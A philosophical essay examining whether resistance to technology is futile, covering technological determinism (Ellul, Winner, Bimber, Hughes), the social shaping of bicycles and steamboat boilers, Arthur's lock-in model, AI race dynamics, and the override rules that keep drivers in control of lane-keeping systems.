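# Is resistance futile? Technological control, user agency and meaningful human control of automated systems

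## The argument and the words it depends on

"Resistance is futile" is a catchphrase of the Borg, a collective of part-machine, part-living beings in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The Borg have no individual wills, and they announce the phrase as they absorb other species. Writers on technology use it as shorthand for the claim that technology now controls human beings and that opposing it achieves nothing. Others reply that people still shape technologies as designers, users and citizens. The dispute has intensified as machines have begun to drive cars and trade shares with little step-by-step human direction.

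The phrase "resistance is futile" predates the Borg: M. G. Michael and Katina Michael (2015), in *Resistance Is Not Futile, nil desperandum*, found it in Arthur J. Burks's 1930 short story *Monsters of Moyen*. They also found similar lines in *Doctor Who* and in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where a guard bellows "Resistance is useless!" at two prisoners. In these stories, the stronger party says the line and stands to gain if the listener believes it.

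In *Borg Complex* (2013), a post on his blog The Frailest Thing, the technology and culture writer L. M. Sacasas applied that label to commentators who assert or assume that resistance to technology is futile. He cited Nathan Harden's forecast that half of the roughly 4,500 American colleges and universities would disappear within fifty years and that nothing could stop the technology responsible. He also cited Phil Libin, then head of the software company Evernote, who predicted that within three years it would seem "barbaric" to go without glasses that overlay information on the world, as Google Glass did. Sacasas listed eight symptoms, among them using "Luddite" as a casual insult, acknowledging people's worries only to dismiss them, and predicting a bleak future for anyone who resists. Axbom has since applied the list to current talk about AI, including the stock reply that the next version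 will fix the current one's faults.

Sacasas conceded that finding these symptoms in the way people talk does not show their forecasts to be wrong. Libin's forecast did fail, as Sacasas pointed out in *Resistance Is Futile*, a 2021 talk that he published in his newsletter The Convivial Society. But Harden's still has decades to run, and one failed forecast about a pair of glasses is weak evidence about other forecasts. Sacasas's stronger complaint is that such talk stops people from deliberating about an outcome they take to be settled, lets them avoid responsibility for it because supposedly nobody could have prevented it, and may help to bring it about.

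He pressed the point against the promotion of AI in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* (2025). He suggested that people who really thought adoption was inevitable would hardly need to impose it, and yet Ohio State University has mandated AI use as part of its "AI Fluency" initiative and Purdue University has made "AI competency" a graduation requirement. This is only suggestive, because even an inevitable change has to come about through somebody's decisions, and a believer can answer that these mandates are how it is coming about. The mandates do count against the idea that nobody is directing the process, since two identifiable universities made decisions they could have made differently.

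In their editorial in *Technology and Society*, the Michaels answer the catchphrase by citing the trade unions that formed during the Industrial Revolution as proof that people can challenge entrenched power and defeat it. The unions did win a great deal from employers, but that doesn't show that they changed how the machinery developed. The example bears more directly on whether resistance is worth the trouble than on whether anyone can stop a technology.

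### The argument in four premises

No canonical text states the whole argument, so I have reconstructed it below from claims that different writers make separately. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek uses the catchphrase "resistance is futile" differently, to question whether freedom should be understood as resistance. The argument is worth setting out because, as Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), disputes about the future of AI are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes.

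The bluntest recent statement of the argument's first half comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the future course of civilization. Humanity on their account resembles a stream running down into a valley: people can put barriers in its way, and the barriers will delay the water without changing where it ends up. Add the complaint that users have to take technology as they find it, and the worry that automated machines are too fast or too complex to correct, and the argument has four premises:

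1. Nobody directs technological development.
2. Nobody can refuse a technology or stop it.
3. Users cannot alter the technologies they receive.
4. Once automated systems are running, people cannot effectively intervene.

Two conclusions seem to follow. One is descriptive: technology, not humanity, is in control. The other is practical: resistance is pointless.

Even if people cannot prevent a technology, it does not follow that resisting it is pointless. Death is inevitable, but medicine is not pointless, because people care when and how they die. The argument needs a further premise, such as that resistance is worth attempting only if it can prevent the outcome altogether. Few people would accept that premise if it were stated outright. A delay may be worth having, and so may better terms for the workers or patients whom the technology affects. Barnett and colleagues allow that people may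 be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, even though they think forgoing it is beyond human capabilities.

Sacasas's essay in The Convivial Society quotes at length from *Computer Power and Human Reason* by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who went further. Weizenbaum recalled a university officer who defended a contested policy by asking what good a moral stand would have done. He answered that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself. This is a demanding ethical view, and anyone who judges acts only by their results will reject it, but the point about delay doesn't depend on it.

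Barnett and colleagues noticed the gap and filled it with a different premise, that full automation is desirable. They expect it to bring material abundance and medical cures to billions of people, who would go without these benefits for every year of delay. Someone who shares their expectations has reason to accept this argument, but it changes the conclusion. Resistance can do this harm only if it can cause delay, so the argument implies that resistance is harmful, which is nearly the opposite of futile. A reader who expected full automation to go badly could accept everything they write about inevitability and still conclude that people should delay it for as long as they can.

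Other critics attack the descriptive half. Luke Drago, a technology entrepreneur, replied to the essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog that people have steered technology before and may be able to do so again. In *Technocalvinism*, he defends "differential" development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. Whether he is right depends on the history and on what counts as steering.

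### Influence, control and user agency

*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control in a way that applies to both machines and societies. An agent controls a situation when it has enough influence to make the situation develop, or stay, the way the agent prefers. Control is therefore influence above a threshold, where influence means making some difference to what happens. The agent exercises control through a feedback loop, in which it perceives the situation, acts to bring it closer to what it prefers, and perceives the result. To do this, it must be able to perceive and act. It also needs some independence, because if other forces affect the situation too strongly, it no longer makes sense to say that the agent controls it, though the agent may still influence it.

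Someone can therefore lose control and still keep a good deal of influence. Many writers on inevitability overlook this, moving from the fair observation that no one controls the course of technology to the suggestion that nobody's choices make any difference.

The definition also exposes a second gap in the argument. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that no human being is in control, not that technology is. Nobody controls the weather, but the weather isn't in control of anything either, because there is no state of affairs that it prefers and works to maintain. A single machine can be in control in a modest way, as a thermostat is when it holds a room at a set temperature. Technology as a whole seems to have no such target, and anyone who thinks it does needs to say what the target is.

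An automated system can influence a car without controlling it, as lane-keeping assistance shows. The European Union's General Safety Regulation defines an emergency lane-keeping system as one that helps the driver keep a safe position relative to the lane or road boundary, at least when the car is leaving its lane, or about to, and a collision might be imminent. If a driver steers towards the line to avoid a fallen branch, the system might wrongly detect drifting and turn the wheel back. If the driver pushes through the tug and clears the branch, the system has changed the effort the driver needed and perhaps, for a moment, the car's path, but the car has still gone where the driver wanted.

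The driver stays above the threshold partly because United Nations rules on steering equipment limit the force needed to override the system. In the test for corrective steering, which Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* reproduces, a tester drives along a marked road, lets the car head out of its lane until the system intervenes, and then overrides it by hand. The car passes if this takes no more than 50 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram weight. UNECE, the United Nations commission that publishes the rules, applies the same limit to emergency steering functions.

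If a car with the same software resisted with ten times that force, a determined driver might still shift its path by a few centimetres, but would have influence without control. A sleepy driver can end up in much the same position in the original car, because a right to override does little for someone who does not notice the danger or cannot react in time. The 50-newton limit therefore secures one condition of control, the physical ability to override, but drivers remain responsible for staying alert.

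User agency, the third notion, is a user's capacity to choose, redirect, alter or refuse what a technology does for or to them. Drivers exercise it when they push through the tug on the wheel or switch the system off, which the European Union's technical rules for lane-keeping recognise they may do if it intervenes needlessly. A person can have plenty of user agency and no control over anything that matters much. The Michaels defend resistance, but they think consumers are ordinarily in this position, choosing among endless television channels and phone brands with little or no say over how companies are held accountable for what they do.

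### Autonomous systems and autonomous technology

The word "autonomous" is confusing here because it has two uses. An autonomous system is a machine that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction. "Autonomous technology" refers to the thesis that technology as a whole develops by its own logic, beyond human direction.

Automated lane keeping, which does more than the assistance in the example, is an autonomous system by this definition. According to UNECE's regulation on Automated Lane Keeping Systems, it steers and sets the speed for extended periods without further driver command, and the activated system is "in primary control of the vehicle". The driver can still take over. Calling the system autonomous does not imply that the technology developed by its own logic, and in fact a committee wrote the conditions for approving it.

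Adam Elkus separates two corresponding fears in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019). One goes back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener considered a machine that plays a game against its designer. The machine can learn to win, even though all its powers came from the designer, if the legal moves are knowable, an unambiguous criterion scores them as better or worse, and the machine can adjust its play to score higher. The danger here comes from a particular device and the instructions people gave it.

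The other fear comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose book *Autonomous Technology* gave the thesis its name. The fear is that people adopt technologies to improve their lives, come to depend on them, and end up organising their lives around keeping the technologies going. Elkus gives the example of software with a bug that users work around for so long that they forget it is a bug. His larger example is military. Armed forces adopt information technology to become more flexible and decentralised, but generals who now have a video link cannot resist commanding corporals directly. As engagements speed up, analysts advise handing still more decisions to machines. Elkus's point is that no hidden machine intelligence is manipulating this process, though an observer might suspect one.

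Elkus illustrates this pattern but does not measure how common it is. The story can also be read less fatalistically, since generals and analysts take every step in it. Still, the distinction helps sort the four premises. The claims that nobody directs technology and that nobody can refuse it belong to the thesis of autonomous technology. The claim that people cannot intervene in running systems is about autonomous systems. Engineers and lawyers have this claim in mind when they ask for meaningful human control, which keeps a system responsive to human reasons and people responsible for what it does. The two kinds of claim are independent, since society might have been able to ban a car that its driver cannot stop, and might be unable to give up cars even if every driver had a working brake.

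### Three levels of control

Flemisch and colleagues place the individual human and machine inside larger systems: organisations, societies and finally the planet. Most of the argument needs only three levels: the person using a device, the organisation running it and the society that permits it. Control often works differently at each level. A driver's control is mostly direct, exercised in the moment with hands and feet. Organisations and societies mostly act beforehand, through rules and training that shape what happens later, which Flemisch and colleagues call indirect control.

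Lane keeping shows all three. The driver can override a correction but has no say in whether new cars come with the system. A haulage firm might forbid its drivers to switch it off. The European Union has made the system compulsory, but according to its technical rules, vehicles with hydraulic power steering got two extra years to comply. That was a small decision, but it was clearly one about how fast a technology spreads. "You cannot refuse this" is close to the truth for the buyer of a new car, but it is false for the legislators because they could repeal the requirement.

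The university mandates follow the same pattern. A Purdue student who wants a degree cannot avoid the AI requirement, but Purdue could drop it. Virginia Dignum, a professor of artificial intelligence at Umeå University, argued on the Carnegie Council's podcast that technology reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build and who benefits. The student may agree but add that she did not make those decisions. Sacasas accepts this point, writing that agency and responsibility are unequally distributed and that talk of inevitability hides the people who have the most of both.

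People at one level can also lose control of a system while people at another level keep some. On May 6, 2010, large numbers of automated trading programs, together with other factors, caused a sudden stock market crash. Flemisch and colleagues describe the speed and scale of such trading as no longer manageable by humans, and this was true for traders during the crash. Regulators later introduced extra rules for the market. The rules could not undo the crash and may not prevent another, but they show that regulators could still intervene in the years after it, even though traders could not do so at the time.

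Part of the confusion comes from the word "nobody". "Nobody can change this" may mean that no person can change it alone, or that no group can change it together, and the first can be true while the second is false. The Michaels can therefore call most consumer choices meaningless and still point to the unions. A manufacturer won't change anything because one shopper declines to upgrade a phone, but it might if ten thousand workers strike together.

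A claim can also be false for individuals but true at a larger scale. Anyone may live without a particular machine, and some people do, even if no country could keep that machine out of the world. Barnett and colleagues make their claim at the largest scale, where no organisation or legislature is in charge. Any nation that declines to adopt AI, they argue, will quickly fall far behind the rest, so a society can decide what it allows on its own roads but have very little say over what gets built abroad. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, accepts that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but objects that their argument leaves out the possibility that this could change. His objection doesn't show that coordination will improve, but it does show that inevitability for the whole species rests on the assumption that states and companies will keep failing to coordinate, as well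 as on physics and economics.

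## Whether technology develops by its own logic

The premise that nobody directs technological development can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that no person or institution steers technology as a whole, just as nobody steers the growth of a language. The stronger reading is that technology follows its own course and people merely carry it out. Technological determinism adds that this course is fixed and determines how society changes.

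Historians of technology mostly reject the stronger claims. According to Perspectives on History (2014), the magazine of the American Historical Association, most research in the field undermines the belief that inventions rather than people drive change. The magazine also says that technology would have no history if it had no human causes. This is hasty, because mountains have a history without human causes, and the best-known advocates of the opposing view never denied that people invent technology.

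### Efficiency as the selector

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, argued in *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964) that people invent techniques but no longer choose among them. He used "technique" to mean all the methods, in any field of activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that are the most efficient available at a given stage. A filing system and an athlete's training schedule are both techniques in this sense.

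Ellul argued that once people compare methods by their results, one comes out ahead and there is nothing left to decide, just as nobody decides that four is greater than three. When surgeons become able to perform an operation that used to be impossible, no one really chooses whether it will enter medicine. Firms and armies that keep an inferior method lose ground to those that drop it, so the better method spreads whether or not anyone likes its side effects. Ellul called this selection "automatism". Each new method also creates problems that call for further methods, and thousands of people solve these piecemeal without seeing the whole. He called this growth "self-augmentation".

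None of this requires machines to have a will. Ellul also did not think the outcome was inevitable. In his foreword to the American edition, he accepted that his forecast would prove wrong if enough people recognised the threat to their freedom and acted on it.

The argument's weak point is the word "efficient". Efficiency compares what a method produces with what it uses up, so which method ranks higher depends on what someone has decided to count on each side. A boiler with thin walls is cheap per mile travelled, but it looks much less efficient if the passengers it kills are counted.

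Ellul could reply that in modern societies nobody chooses afresh how to judge techniques, because cost and output have become the default standard and proposals made in other terms rarely succeed. This may well be true, but techniques would then win because people have accepted that standard, which they can still dispute.

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) describes reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to suit the available means, which can happen even where no method is clearly best. An organisation that already has a tool, along with the staff, suppliers and debts that came with it, looks for goals that will keep the tool in use. For example, a space agency that has landed people on the Moon still has its rockets and engineers, so it has a strong reason to find another destination that needs them. Winner listed other ways in which large technical organisations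 do this: they try to control the markets they sell in and influence the agencies that regulate them, they promote the needs they serve, and they find crises that justify expansion.

Reverse adaptation is easier to observe than automatism, and it doesn't depend on technology having aims. The people in the organisation have aims, which include keeping the organisation going. What has changed is that the purpose for which the public paid no longer governs the work. The managers may have a great deal of control while the public has lost most of its own, so "nobody directs this" would be the wrong description. (Winner's later and better-known argument, that the design of an artefact can itself settle who has power, concerns a different question.)

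### Three readings of determinism

Critics often call both Ellul and Winner determinists. The political scientist Bruce Bimber thought the label covers quite different claims, and he distinguished norm-based, law-like and unintended-consequences readings of it. Sacasas summarises Bimber's analysis in a review of the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*

On the norm-based reading, technology seems to run by itself because people have let efficiency and productivity replace other standards of judgement. Ellul's argument fits this reading once he concedes that selection depends on a standard. The reading leaves room for choice, at least in principle, because a society can drop a norm it has adopted. The norm is still a real cause while people hold it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a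 remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has consequences even if it is false.

On the unintended-consequences reading, people choose technologies but cannot foresee or contain the results. Choice is real here too, though poorly informed. An outcome nobody foresaw may have been one of many that were possible, so the failure to foresee it is not evidence that technology follows a fixed course.

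Only the law-like reading excludes choice. On this reading, the present state of technology and the laws of nature together determine technology's next stage, and society has to follow regardless of what anyone believes or wants. Bimber argued that only this reading should be called technological determinism. After examining the debate about whether Karl Marx was a determinist, he concluded that any theory of history strict enough to qualify would be implausible.

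The economist Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* is the standard example of the law-like reading, but it is more cautious than that label suggests. It calls it obvious that machines make history in some sense and equally clear that they do not make all of it. Heilbroner did think that technologies come in a fixed order, with the steam mill following the hand mill. He pointed out that inventors often reach the same device independently at about the same time and rarely leap far beyond existing knowledge. These are good reasons to think that some inventions cannot come before others, but they don't establish which of the devices possible at a given time people will build, or in what form. Heilbroner also confined his thesis largely to a period in which markets had set technical change loose while the public agencies that might guide it were still rudimentary. If he was right, stronger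 agencies could end that period.

### How the bicycle got its shape

The main objection to the idea that technology follows a fixed course is that technical considerations underdetermine design, meaning they rule out many options without singling one out. The philosopher Feenberg, in *Democratic Rationalization*, splits this objection into two claims. The first is that engineers usually have more than one workable solution to a problem, so something other than engineering has to settle the choice. The second, which Feenberg finds harder to grasp but more conclusive, is that people often change their minds about what the problem is while they are solving it.

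His example comes from *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* by the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984), which traces how the low-wheeled bicycle that people ride today replaced the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Riders at the time called the high-wheeler the "Ordinary", and it acquired the nickname "penny-farthing" only after it had become less common.

Makers had a sound technical reason for the big wheel. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn moved the rider forward by one wheel circumference. With so simple a drive, the only way to go further per turn was to enlarge the wheel, and makers went up to 60 inches across (Scientific American, 1973). A wheel of that size covers nearly 16 feet per turn of the pedals, about as far as a modern bicycle goes with a chain and two sprockets.

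With direct drive, a fast bicycle needed a large wheel, but not everyone wanted speed most. Pinch and Bijker therefore begin with "relevant social groups", whose members attach the same meaning to a device, and hold that something is a problem only if it is a problem for one of these groups. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists four such groups for the Ordinary: its producers, its young athletic riders, women cyclists and anti-cyclists.

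The height and danger of the Ordinary were part of its appeal to young men. Paul Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, repeats Pinch and Bijker's description of it as a "macho machine" for these riders, and adds that women and elderly men saw it as dangerous. People also questioned whether women should ride at all. In 1885, a magazine columnist told a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church on Sunday. The anti-cyclists wanted fewer bicycles of any kind. A clergyman who toured by bicycle reported that people threw stones at him and pushed sticks into his wheels, especially in villages where school had just finished.

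These groups wanted different things, and makers offered different machines. Some modified the high-wheeler to make falls less likely, as in the Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879. Harry Lawson's Bicyclette, from about the same time, had lower wheels and a chain that drove the rear wheel. Some of the modified high-wheelers went into commercial production, while the Bicyclette failed commercially. Tracing a straight line from the earliest bicycles to the present makes the Bicyclette a milestone and the Facile a curiosity, which Pinch and Bijker call a distortion of hindsight.

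The air-filled tyre helped to settle the contest between high-wheeled and low-wheeled bicycles. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in the late 1880s to reduce vibration, which troubled riders of low-wheeled machines far more than racers on high ones. The trade press found it funny, and Today in Science History quotes the *Irish Cyclist* on the word "pneumatic": "Something to do with air, isn't it?" Then a rider on Dunlop's tyres beat every competitor on solid ones in his first race. Harvey DuCros was among the losers, and his brother Arthur had the new tyres fitted to the pair's low-wheeled "Safety" bicycles. By the same account, the brothers won all the English and French races the following year.

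Racers had seen no need for a cure for vibration, but the air tyre's speed gave them a reason to want it. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a survey of the approach, calls this closure by redefinition, in which controversy over a design ends because people come to see the problem differently. Controversy can also end by rhetorical closure, when somebody declares that no problem remains, as makers of supposedly safe high-wheelers did in their advertisements. By the end of the century, nineteen years after the Bicyclette on Rosen's account, the low-wheeled machine with air tyres suited racers as well as women and older men who did not want to fall.

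A determinist can fairly object that the better machine won. The low-wheeler with a chain and air tyres was at least as fast as the Ordinary and much safer, and it is hard to imagine any society keeping the Ordinary for general use once both were on sale. The groups could agree only because the chain and the tyre made speed compatible with safety. The bicycle is therefore good evidence that nobody in 1879 could have predicted the winner from engineering alone, but weaker evidence that a different design might have won in the end.

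The recumbent, a later bicycle, suggests that more efficient designs do not win automatically. Its rider leans back with the pedals in front, and it proved faster than the upright racing bicycle. Cycling's governing body banned it from races in 1934, and it has remained uncommon ever since. The ban may not be the whole explanation, since recumbents have drawbacks in traffic and on hills. But even in racing, where one would expect efficiency to decide which design is used, a committee decided that speed would not be the only test.

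*The Social Construction of Technology* describes design as continuing until the artefact poses no problem for any relevant group, but in the bicycle's case the anti-cyclists lost and never got one they could accept. The same work says that researchers have neglected structural factors, such as differences in power between groups. People can choose a design even though some of those affected have no say.

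### From a demand for safety to a thickness of metal

Buyers and racers mostly selected the bicycle's design, but in Feenberg's history of steamboat boilers a legislature had that role. In the early nineteenth century Americans relied on steamboats much as they now rely on cars and aircraft, and the boilers often exploded when they weakened with age or when crews pushed them too hard. After several deadly accidents in 1816, the city of Philadelphia asked experts how to build safer boilers. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in the city, studied boiler construction at the request of Congress and issued detailed recommendations in 1837. Boilermakers and steamboat owners resisted, and Congress, hesitant to interfere with private property, did not pass effective laws until 1852. Feenberg reports that 5,000 people died in steamboat accidents between the Philadelphia inquiry and the passage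 of those laws.

The law required changes to steamboat boilers, such as thicker walls and safety valves, and the accident rate fell sharply. Feenberg argues that legislation would hardly have been necessary if technical considerations had determined the design. A boiler with thin walls could drive the boat, and the owners could point out that ticket sales kept growing. How much risk to accept was a social question, which legislators answered with an engineering specification.

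Feenberg calls such a specification a technical code. Once engineers have absorbed it, they see the thicker wall as part of what a boiler is rather than as an extra expense for safety, and anyone who builds a cheaper boiler without it is breaking the law. This helps explain why technology can seem to follow its own logic. An engineer who consults the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' uniform codes finds a list of requirements but no record of the 36 years of lobbying behind them.

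Technical knowledge mattered here too. Congress needed to know why boilers burst before it could write a sensible rule, and no law could have made thin iron strong. This social demand did become a standard, late and after great harm, but the case does not show that every social demand can.

Determinists also claim that society must adapt to whatever its machines require, and Feenberg tests this claim against the debate over the British Factory Bill of 1844. Factory owners treated child labour as a requirement of their machines, which had been built with children in mind. Sir James Graham told Parliament that cutting the hours of women and children would conflict with the time it took to pay off machinery, and that, given foreign competition, such a step "would be fatal". Parliament limited the working day anyway, later laws removed children from the factories, and British industry survived.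 According to Feenberg, employers made factory work more intensive, and designers came to assume that workers would have the skill and discipline of people who had been to school. He adds that more intensive work was incompatible with the earlier conditions in any case. This weakens the example a little, because it suggests that industry might have moved away from child labour even without the law, but Graham's prediction was still wrong.

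### Large systems and momentum

Large systems such as railways have taken different forms in different places, which suggests that people choose them as well as single devices such as bicycles and boilers. The Understanding Society blog post *technological inevitability* (2008) cites Frank Dobbin's comparison of how the United States, Britain and France used the railway. It also argues that the grain elevators and futures market that grew up in Chicago to handle grain arriving by rail were only one of several arrangements that would have worked about as well.

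According to the post, the historian Thomas Hughes takes contingency even more seriously. In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes compared the growth of electricity supply in several cities between 1880 and 1930. Although the physics of electric current was the same in both cities, London had a patchwork of small utilities because local authorities guarded their independence, while in Chicago one company came to dominate and built large central stations.

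But Hughes also accepted part of the determinist's case. He argued that people can shape a system fairly easily while it is young, but that as it grows it gathers what he called technological momentum: staff with specialised skills, purpose-built machinery, expensive structures, and organisations whose members depend on it. A mature system therefore shapes society more than society shapes it. Lock-in, where switching costs too much for anyone acting alone, is one way this can happen.

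Hughes's early case study was German chemistry. BASF had learned to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, and during the First World War it built huge plants to supply explosives as well as fertiliser. After the war it had engineers and equipment for high-pressure chemistry and too little for them to do. The company turned first to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. When oil became cheap, synthetic petrol could not compete. In December 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, signed an agreement in which the Nazi government guaranteed it a price and a market. Hughes argued that the company's commitment to the process helped to draw it towards the regime. This is also close to a textbook case of reverse adaptation, since the chemists had the means first and then looked for uses. But it is only one case, and with so much money at stake the company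 also had ordinary commercial motives, which are hard to separate from momentum.

Momentum supports a weaker version of premise 1, that nobody can easily redirect a large system once it has matured. This is often true, but it doesn't show that nobody directs the system. Executives at IG Farben decided on methanol, then on petrol, then on the agreement with the government, and they stayed on course because of the loss they would suffer by leaving it. Hughes denied that momentum is irresistible, and mentioned the American car industry, which had to change direction after the oil embargo of 1973 raised the price of fuel. That shock was severe, but a large enough tax or a strict enough law could in principle also change a system's course.

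David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive. Londoners in the 1880s could have planned a unified grid, but few could have known why they would want one. Momentum and ignorance make it quite likely that a society will end up with systems it would not have chosen, even if it had every opportunity to choose others.

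### Chosen in every part

The development of steamboats before 1852 illustrates the part of premise 1 that still holds. People chose every part of it, but nobody directed it as a whole. Each boiler's maker decided how thick its walls would be, its owner decided what to pay for, the captain decided how hard to run it, and passengers decided to board. Nobody decided that 5,000 people should die, and nobody could keep the number down to a level they preferred.

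Competition makes this kind of pattern hard to escape, and Ellul's argument is stronger if it rests on competition instead of efficiency. An owner who fitted thicker walls when his rivals did not had higher costs, and had to hope passengers would pay more for safety. He had a choice, but an observer could have predicted what most owners would do. Over time, owners who fitted thicker walls might have gone out of business, leaving a fleet of cheap, dangerous boats, an outcome no one had wanted.

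The answer depends partly on scale, as it does in Barnett and colleagues' argument about nations that decline AI. A historian who studies a few decades of boiler design finds inquiries, lobbying and votes, while one who studies several centuries of warfare and trade may mainly see states with weaker technologies losing to states with stronger ones. The media scholar Chandler, in *Technological or Media Determinism*, warns that it is difficult if not impossible to prove rigorously how far technology conditions society. Claims about the long run are especially hard to test because there is only one world history to study.

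Even on the long view, states and companies have aims and technology does not, and competition limits what each state or company can achieve alone. Congress removed that limit for steamboat owners by imposing the same rule on all of them, so an owner who installed a safe boiler no longer lost money to one who did not. From 1852 Congress directed the thickness of American boiler walls, which nobody had done in 1840. It could do so because every owner was subject to its laws, whereas competing states have no common lawmaker.

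## Whether a technology can be refused, slowed or stopped

Premise 2, that nobody can refuse a technology or stop it, is most plausible as a claim about how much people give up by refusing and how little their refusal changes. A steamboat owner who refused to run thin-walled boilers in 1840, for example, could keep his own passengers safer but could not protect passengers on other boats. Defenders of the premise usually argue either that everyone else already uses the technology or that a rival will build it anyway. A remedy for one of these problems may not solve the other.

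### How a technology becomes hard to leave

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that sensible individual choices can commit an economy to a technology that is not the best one available. This can happen when a technology has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more valuable to each adopter as more people adopt it. Its makers may improve it as they gain experience, or users may benefit from having the same thing as other people. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, the distance between a railway's rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it.

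Arthur had worked out the model in an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). People arrive one at a time, each with a worn-out machine to replace, and choose between technologies A and B. What a person gets from either one is a private preference plus a benefit that grows with the number of earlier adopters:

payoff = private preference + (benefit per earlier adopter × number of earlier adopters)

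Suppose an adopter values A at 10 and B at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. If 30 people already have A and 40 have B, then A is worth 13 to her and B is worth 12, so she picks A. Once B leads by more than 20 adopters, the value they add exceeds her 2-point preference for A, and she picks B. At a lead of 50, B is worth 3 more to her than A, so she would pick A only if paid more than 3.

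Arthur assumed that half the adopters lean the other way. Suppose they value B at 10 and A at 8, and the two groups arrive in random order. As long as neither technology leads by more than 20, everyone follows their own taste and the lead drifts back and forth. Eventually, by chance, one technology gets more than 20 ahead. From then on everyone chooses it, whatever their taste, and its lead grows with each arrival. This is called lock-in, and with these numbers it happens after about 440 adoptions on average, with A and B equally likely to win. An observer who knew everyone's preferences but not their order of arrival could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

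A small push can therefore matter a lot early on but hardly at all later. If ten enthusiasts adopt A before anyone else arrives, A's chance of winning rises from a half to about three quarters. If ten newcomers choose A on principle when B is 50 ahead, B's lead falls to 40, and the next person who prefers A is still better off choosing B. The ten are worse off than if they had chosen B, and they haven't changed anyone else's choice.

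If a larger group of 31 newcomers in a row agreed to take A, B's lead would fall to 19, and people who liked A better would start choosing it again. B would be the strong favourite, but A could still win. All but the last of the 31 would have done better for themselves by taking B, though, so the group would need a binding promise, a subsidy or a law to keep its members to the agreement. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a technology that has lost in this way, but a large enough one can shift the market and drive out the winner.

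His simplest illustration is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once most of them keep to one side, a driver who prefers the other cannot safely use it. A government can still switch everyone over, as Sweden did one morning in September 1967, when it moved all its traffic from the left to the right.

Arthur's adopters must choose either A or B, so his model directly covers switching between technologies, not going without them. It extends to going without when people who abstain also benefit from others abstaining. For example, parents who would rather not give their daughter a smartphone will find this easier if most of her classmates don't have one either. But someone can give up an electric toothbrush regardless of how many others do, so lock-in is no obstacle in that case.

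Some technologies also become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive once engineers have dammed the best sites, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Even when a technology becomes more attractive as it spreads, it is hard to show that the wrong one won. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have turned out better than petrol cars if they had received the same development, and that petrol gained its decisive lead between 1896 and 1898. He may be right, but we can't test this because steam cars never received that development.

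### "If we stop, others will not"

Other people's choices can make a technology more attractive, as in Arthur's model, or more dangerous to do without, as in a race. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a Discover Magazine article by an ethicist at UMass Boston's Applied Ethics Center, includes a version of the race argument in which the Russians are "already doing so". The ethicist considers such arguments misleading, but the pressure they describe can be real.

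Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. This is a collective-action problem, in which choices that are reasonable for each member of a group produce a result that is bad for all of them. A fine of 2 for racing would solve it, because each company would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other did. The boiler law of 1852 worked in much the same way.

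Racing alone might instead be worth only 2 if a company that races ahead is likely to lose control of what it builds. Each company would then prefer to slow down if it trusted the other to do so, and a reliable way of checking might be enough without a fine. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is about which set of numbers is closer to the truth. In either case, "others will not" is a prediction, and companies that believe it have a reason to race, which would make it true.

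ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines how an American slowdown would affect Chinese labs. The article puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow so closely. Chinese labs train on the output of American models and copy methods that American labs have proven. If American labs delayed the release of each new model by another six months, Chinese labs would have to wait longer for the models they learn from, and the gap might barely change. Restricting American labs' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

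These estimates depend heavily on how much a rival gains by following the leader. A lead of half a year also might not last through a pause of several years. Still, the usual argument depends on a rival keeping up its speed whatever the leader does, which is doubtful when the rival gets much of that speed from the leader.

### Acting early or late

Collingridge's dilemma is that people can easily change a technology only before they know what it will do. This makes early action harder than in Arthur's example, where adopters know from the start that they prefer A. Real early adopters may not know which technology they will prefer after ten years of use, or how either will affect people who never chose it. By the time they find out, B may be 50 ahead, and knowing that they would have preferred A does not make switching any easier.

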